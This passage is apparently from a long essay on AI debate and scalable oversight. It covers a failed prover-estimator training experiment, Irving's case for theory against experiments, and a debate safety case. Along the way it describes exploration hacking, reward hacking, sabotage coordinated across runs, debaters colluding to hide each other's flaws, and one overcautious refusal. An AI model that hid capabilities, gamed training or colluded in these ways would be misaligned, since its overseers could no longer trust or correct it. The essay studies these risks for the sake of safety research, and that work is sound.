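| | Original protocol | Guan and Hou's version |
|---|---|---|
| How the estimator learns | by competing with the prover | from a larger AI model's labels for sub-claims |
| The prover's challenge | argues that a probability is too high or too low | only picks a sub-claim |
| The estimator's strategy | a best response to the prover | whatever it has learned after a few updates |
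| The sub-claims | a stable decomposition of the claim | often unrelated to the claim |

Learning from labels should make the estimator's task easier, so its failure is a further sign that the model was too weak or the labels too unreliable. But because the estimator learned from labels, Guan and Hou did not test whether competition can teach an estimator to give good probabilities. In real use, a developer would need the protocol because nobody could supply reliable labels for all the sub-claims.

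Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, and these did not clearly improve either. This is some evidence against the simplest scale explanation, that a slightly larger model would have been enough. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days and, at one prover update every five rounds, would have included only 24 prover updates.

The earlier success of Arnesen and colleagues suggests that a model's training matters as well as its size. They also used an eight-billion-parameter model and questions from the same collection of stories, but their model was trained first on debates by people and by GPT-4, then on about 15,000 pairs of speeches. Their debaters had an easier task, since they only had to argue for an answer, not divide it into logically connected parts.

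Guan and Hou propose a more careful sequence for future attempts. Researchers would first check that the labels are reliable and that the prover can write relevant sub-claims. They would then train the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and only then let the prover and estimator learn together. Finally, they would test arguments with hidden flaws, which this experiment did not include. Such a test could also help show whether a Stackelberg equilibrium is harder to reach through training than a dominant strategy, as Li and colleagues expect.

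## The disagreement over relying on proofs or on tests

Guan and Hou's failed attempt at prover-estimator debate is weak evidence of how stronger models would behave. The more successful training experiments also used systems weaker than the ones developers will eventually need to oversee. Researchers disagree about how to prepare for those stronger systems. Some want much more theory, because a theorem can cover systems that nobody has built yet. Others trust only methods that already work on today's models.

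### Irving's case for theory

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before co-founding Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that companies' evidence about alignment all comes from models whose work people can still largely supervise. He expects supervision to become much harder once models pass human level, and a model's behaviour could then change without any sign of it in earlier experiments.

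Irving compared this to the board game Go. A program that trains for long enough against one fixed, weak opponent learns moves that beat only that opponent, and loses badly to a strong player. A model that trains against a fixed judge could go wrong in the same way. He also recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that mostly avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems.

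The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that better ones should carry good behaviour over to new tasks. Irving agreed that more capable models do this better but thought companies were relying on it too heavily. He gave a recent example in which Anthropic's Claude Fable mistook a question about his rental contract for a cyberattack. The example shows that a strong model can still misjudge a situation, but this kind of overcaution is weak evidence that a model will become dangerous.

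Irving described three ways to study systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can experiment on the strongest models available, design small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle, or model a stronger system mathematically. He said that current models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy drops, whereas people can debate for hours. So a theorem can cover a debate of any length, although experiments on current models can't show how a long debate between stronger systems would go.

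He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, because computers can check proofs. But he acknowledges that theory has achieved little so far. Nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that any current oversight method would work on a superintelligent system that relies on its own intuitions. The existing debate theorems cover narrower cases, such as claims with stable decompositions.

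### What the debate safety case rests on

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Irving and colleagues describe theirs as the first detailed safety case for alignment and the first to use theory about training as its central evidence. Earlier safety cases relied mainly on test results.

Their argument compares debate with an ideal process, M, that would be impractical to run. M would produce every possible argument and counterargument and ask human judges about each line of reasoning. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* represents the judges as a function, H, that takes a question and returns a probability for each answer, since people don't always answer the same way. M(H) must then give safe results even when H is noisy or biased. The safety case has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers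 as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. The first claim is mathematical, but the second depends partly on the quality of human judgement.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium | proof | unclear whether fast enough debaters exist |
| Training has settled | rewards stop rising and outputs look reasonable | it may have settled in the wrong place |
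| Training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time | proof for much simpler games | may not apply to neural networks |
| Exploration hacking is the main remaining obstacle | none | "mostly a hunch" |
| The model is not exploration hacking | a test that nobody has yet devised | no reliable method |
| At equilibrium, debate gives nearly the same answers as M | proof | needed a new protocol |
| Small errors do not change M's answers | none | no known way to show this |
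| Human judges have no large systematic bias | trial debates | results may hold only where answers are checkable |
| The AI model that imitates those judges is faithful | tests of whether it is able to deceive | may fail for capable models |
| The error rate stays low in use | evidence that retraining works as planned | fails if a few errors could be disastrous |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | threat modelling and a calculation | the developer may not follow the procedure |

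Even a case built around theory relies on proof for only a few of its steps. Buhl and colleagues describe an asymptotic guarantee, which is an argument that a system must be approximately aligned if it performs well enough in training. The guarantee describes a limit that training approaches. It doesn't show that a particular trained model is honest, so a developer needs separate evidence that training has come close enough to the limit.

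They also give a rough bound on how much worse the system could do than an aligned one:

total loss ≤ about ρk√T + ρε′T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions, and ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. Suppose that ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.1%. Ignoring constant factors, the first term is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and the second is 10. After 10 billion decisions, the first is 1 million and the second is 10 million. Most of the possible loss therefore comes at first from the delay in correcting the system, and over a long period from errors that training never removes. Both terms grow in proportion to ρ, so the bound provides little assurance if one decision could be catastrophic.

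An average error rate also doesn't show when the errors will happen. Suppose each run in the datacentre involves 1,000 actions and sabotaging the research takes ten bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1% and independent errors, the chance of ten or more errors in a run is about 1 in 9 million. But a model that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the next one would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues would reset the datacentre between runs to make it harder for the model to coordinate errors across them. Resetting wouldn't stop a model from behaving badly whenever it saw some rare input. Their final check might, because developers would use a research paper only if it survived several separate debates.

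A critic of the safety case argued in an online discussion that fully solving exploration hacking could be almost as hard as solving alignment. For example, a model might know a long password and keep it secret. Anyone could check the password, but the model would almost never produce it by chance, so training would have nothing to reward. Buhl and colleagues need less than a full solution for a system that is only slightly superhuman, but they don't have even this weaker guarantee, which they call a major gap.

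### The case for experiments

Machine learning researchers have made progress for decades by trying things and measuring the results. Irving accepts that this history gives companies good reason to trust experiments, and that they may be right to trust them for alignment too.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, argues that if future systems are largely scaled-up versions of current ones, researchers can develop and test safety methods now and expect the lessons to carry over. For the same reason, it argues that methods with no sign of working on current models are unlikely to work on later ones. This standard supports some confidence in training a solver against a critic, but not in prover-estimator debate.

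Irving says that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, held a related view when they worked together at OpenAI in about 2018. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Later experiments give this view some support but also raise concerns. OpenAI reported that training on good behaviour can improve a model's conduct more widely, while researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it praise dictators. Experimenters discovered both effects before anyone had a good theory of them.

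Experiments have exposed problems with debate too. Barnes found and fixed several other ways to cheat in debates between people before obfuscated arguments appeared. The 2018 theorem had given no reason to expect obfuscated arguments. Irving tells a similar story about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. During development, a version that looked superhuman when it played against itself lost heavily to a human. The team adjusted the training, and the program then beat the human.

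Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised a different objection to theory in a discussion of the safety case. Debaters might raise philosophical questions that human judges have never considered, and people answer such questions slowly and often badly. Irving suggested formalising part of a subject so that debates would rely less on human judgement. Wei Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that a formalisation of a hard philosophical problem is right. Formal accounts of rational choice and ideal prediction had looked good until people found flaws in them.

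Irving answered that Newton's physics is also wrong but works over a wide range of conditions. Physicists began to notice its limits long before they had relativity or quantum theory to replace it. An oversight method could likewise give no answer to questions outside the range where its theory had held up. Wei Dai objected that nobody can formally describe where the philosophical theories are reliable, and that an adversary could exploit the places where they fail.

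Irving's reply is convincing for subjects where people have tested a theory widely enough to know its limits. He acknowledged that refusing questions has a drawback, because an AI system might understand the better theory while its overseers could not use it. The approach would fail if safety depended on having that theory, for example in a contest between AI systems. Wei Dai's objection is strongest for ethics, where no measurement can show that a theory has begun to go wrong.

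### Ways to combine them

In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Alvin Roth, an economist who studied medical clearinghouses and helped redesign the American one, compared market design to building bridges. Simple physics, in which beams are perfectly rigid and gravity is the only force, explains the basic idea of a suspension bridge. But builders also need to know about metal fatigue, soil and wind, which they often have to study with physical models or computer calculations.

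Roth's own work on the clearinghouse shows what he meant. The basic theorems about stable matching cover people applying alone, but American hospitals also had to place couples who wanted jobs near each other. With couples, a stable matching may not exist. Roth and Elliott Peranson tested possible procedures on the rankings from earlier years and kept finding stable matchings. They also found that letting applicants propose instead of hospitals would change the result for only about one applicant in a thousand. These computer experiments showed how much the problems identified in theory mattered in that market.

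Irving proposes a similar division of labour for AI. According to *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on safety methods that improve with computing power, he said in a talk that theory should work out what a method would do in the limit, given enough computing power and data. Experiments should then check whether the theory's conditions hold, such as whether learning has converged.

*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes this approach as a compromise between testing a model and proving that it is safe. Developers would prove that every equilibrium of the training game is honest, then gather evidence that training has reached one. No set of test questions covers every case in advance, and proving that a particular model obeys its specification on every possible input would be ideal but looks very hard.

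Roth gives experiments a larger role than this, because his engineers use them to find problems the theory left out as well as to check the conditions it states. The history of debate supports this larger role. Checking the 2018 theorem's conditions would have shown that real debaters have limited computing power, but researchers learned how a dishonest debater could exploit this limit only by running debates between people.

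Almost everyone in this dispute would use both proofs and tests, so much of the disagreement is about how to divide people and money between them. Irving says the companies do hardly any theory, though Pfau credits Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind with leading the work on prover-estimator debate. Irving has a stake in the answer because Resolution is betting heavily on theory, and company researchers have one because they have built their careers on experiments.

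### Whether a record extends to stronger systems

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect training on human feedback to start failing when tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. AI systems keep taking on harder tasks, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks does not keep up. Past that point, a good record on easier tasks would be weak evidence about harder ones, even if the model itself had changed only gradually.

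In most sciences, people can recover from extrapolating too far. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's work persuaded them otherwise. A similar mistake about a powerful AI system could lead a company to release it before anyone found the error.

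Irving illustrates the point with a made-up example in which each new generation of models has a 20% chance of being weak and a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned. A company would notice that a weak model was useless and try again, but it might not get another chance after releasing a misaligned one. If the risk in each generation were independent, there would be a 67% chance of at least one dangerously misaligned model in five generations. Whatever the real figures, the argument requires only that some alignment failures are both hard to notice and impossible to reverse.

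Irving also points out that released models still reward hack, even though companies have tried hard to stop it. This is evidence that repeated testing has not been enough even where mistakes are recoverable. But Cawley covered a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks, which suggests that repeated testing can substantially reduce reward hacking.

Experiments can also measure how a method's performance changes as the gap between judge and model grows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using tasks that experts can check but other people can't. Researchers could have non-experts attempt these tasks with the help of an oversight method, then score their answers against the experts'. Repeating this with wider gaps would show whether the method degrades gradually or suddenly. A reader of *The Sweet Lesson* pointed to one trend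 of this kind from RLHF. When researchers kept the policy the same size and enlarged the reward model, the rewards stayed closer to true quality during training. Developers will face the harder case in which the policy grows and the human judges stay the same.

A trend is better evidence than a single success, but it could still fail to hold beyond the range that anyone has measured. Proofs partly share this problem. A debate theorem may cover debaters of any strength, but it assumes that human judges make few systematic errors. Researchers can test that assumption only on the arguments that today's debaters produce, and stronger debaters may find arguments that fool people more often.

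### Proofs whose assumptions nobody can check

A proof with untested assumptions is still useful because it breaks a vague question into narrower ones that researchers can work on separately. To find out whether a system is honest, for example, they can ask whether training has settled, whether judges are biased and whether small errors matter. Pfau presents this as a main attraction of safety cases.

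The list can also make an argument look stronger than it is. If each of the eleven steps in the safety case were 95% likely to hold, independently of the others, the whole argument would have only a 57% chance of holding. Some steps are much less than 95% likely to hold.

Buhl and colleagues suggest adding separate arguments, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. If three arguments each had a 10% chance of being wrong and were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1%. But if all three relied on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, that chance could be 5% or more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI-written research is especially likely to share hidden assumptions, because many copies of the same model may produce it.

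Some proposed tests of the assumptions have the same weakness. To check whether Alice is exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed and training Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is evidence that Alice was already playing well. But if Alice and Bob come from the same model, Bob might avoid the arguments that would expose Alice, and the test would wrongly reassure the developer.

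The recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in complexity theory shows what happens when an assumption turns out to be false. The hypothesis said that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the machine-checked proof and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A stronger version of the hypothesis is also false, because it implied the original.

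Many theorems had the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard too". In 2015, for example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that if the strong version held, no method for counting the single-letter edits needed to turn one long text into another could be much faster than the standard one. Their proof is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think a much faster method is impossible. The refutation does not provide such a method, however.

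The main debate theorems do not rely on the hypothesis. The 2018 result uses an established description of the problems in PSPACE, and the later protocols rely on conditions such as stable decompositions. The lower bounds on the judge's work are measured in questions to people or bits the judge reads, so a faster method for 3-SAT doesn't affect them. Debate's value does depend on another unproved belief, that a judge alone could not efficiently solve every problem in PSPACE, but the refutation doesn't settle whether that is true.

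Complexity theorists learned from a public proof that their assumption was false, but a developer might get no such notice about a false assumption in a safety case. If judges were systematically wrong about some kind of argument, debates would still produce confident verdicts and training rewards would still rise. An assumption that nobody can check is therefore more worrying when the results would look good even if it were false.

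### Known weaknesses and missing analysis

Proving that a mechanism has a weakness helps only if the people running it can tell when the weakness matters and have a better alternative. Prover-estimator debate, for instance, gives no answer to questions whose arguments are unstable. That makes it less useful, but the developer knows to use another method for those questions. Obfuscated arguments are a worse weakness because the judge gets an answer with no sign that it is wrong.

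The word limit that Kenton and colleagues placed on the critic is an example of a remedy with little analysis behind it. No theory predicts how capable a critic must be to mislead the same judge in 150 words, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment for each new model. A theorem that identified that level of capability would be valuable even if it showed that the method would soon fail.

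*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, based on a talk by Irving, argues that methods that work up to a known breaking point still have value. But it also describes two possible worlds in which their value would differ greatly. In one, a capable system searches for any gap in its oversight, so a partial solution can create false confidence. In the other, training tends to pull a nearly aligned system towards good behaviour, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one. Nobody knows which description is more accurate.

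In the first world, publishing a weakness could also help the system exploit it. Dresden's voters used a flaw in German election law after newspapers explained it, and a model could learn about flaws in its oversight from published research. But keeping the analysis secret would prevent other researchers from checking it or suggesting a repair.

A mechanism with no proved weakness may have been studied less or, like approval voting, may leave records that reveal less. A comparison of two oversight mechanisms should therefore consider how hard people have looked for faults in each, rather than how many they found.

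People may also keep using a mechanism after learning of its faults, as German lawmakers did with their election law. AI companies would face stronger pressure to do the same if the alternative were expensive. Irving thinks the alignment methods that work may be slower and costlier than the ones that fail, and that companies in an all-out race would find it hard to switch. A method that ran two to ten times slower might be practical only during a coordinated slowdown.
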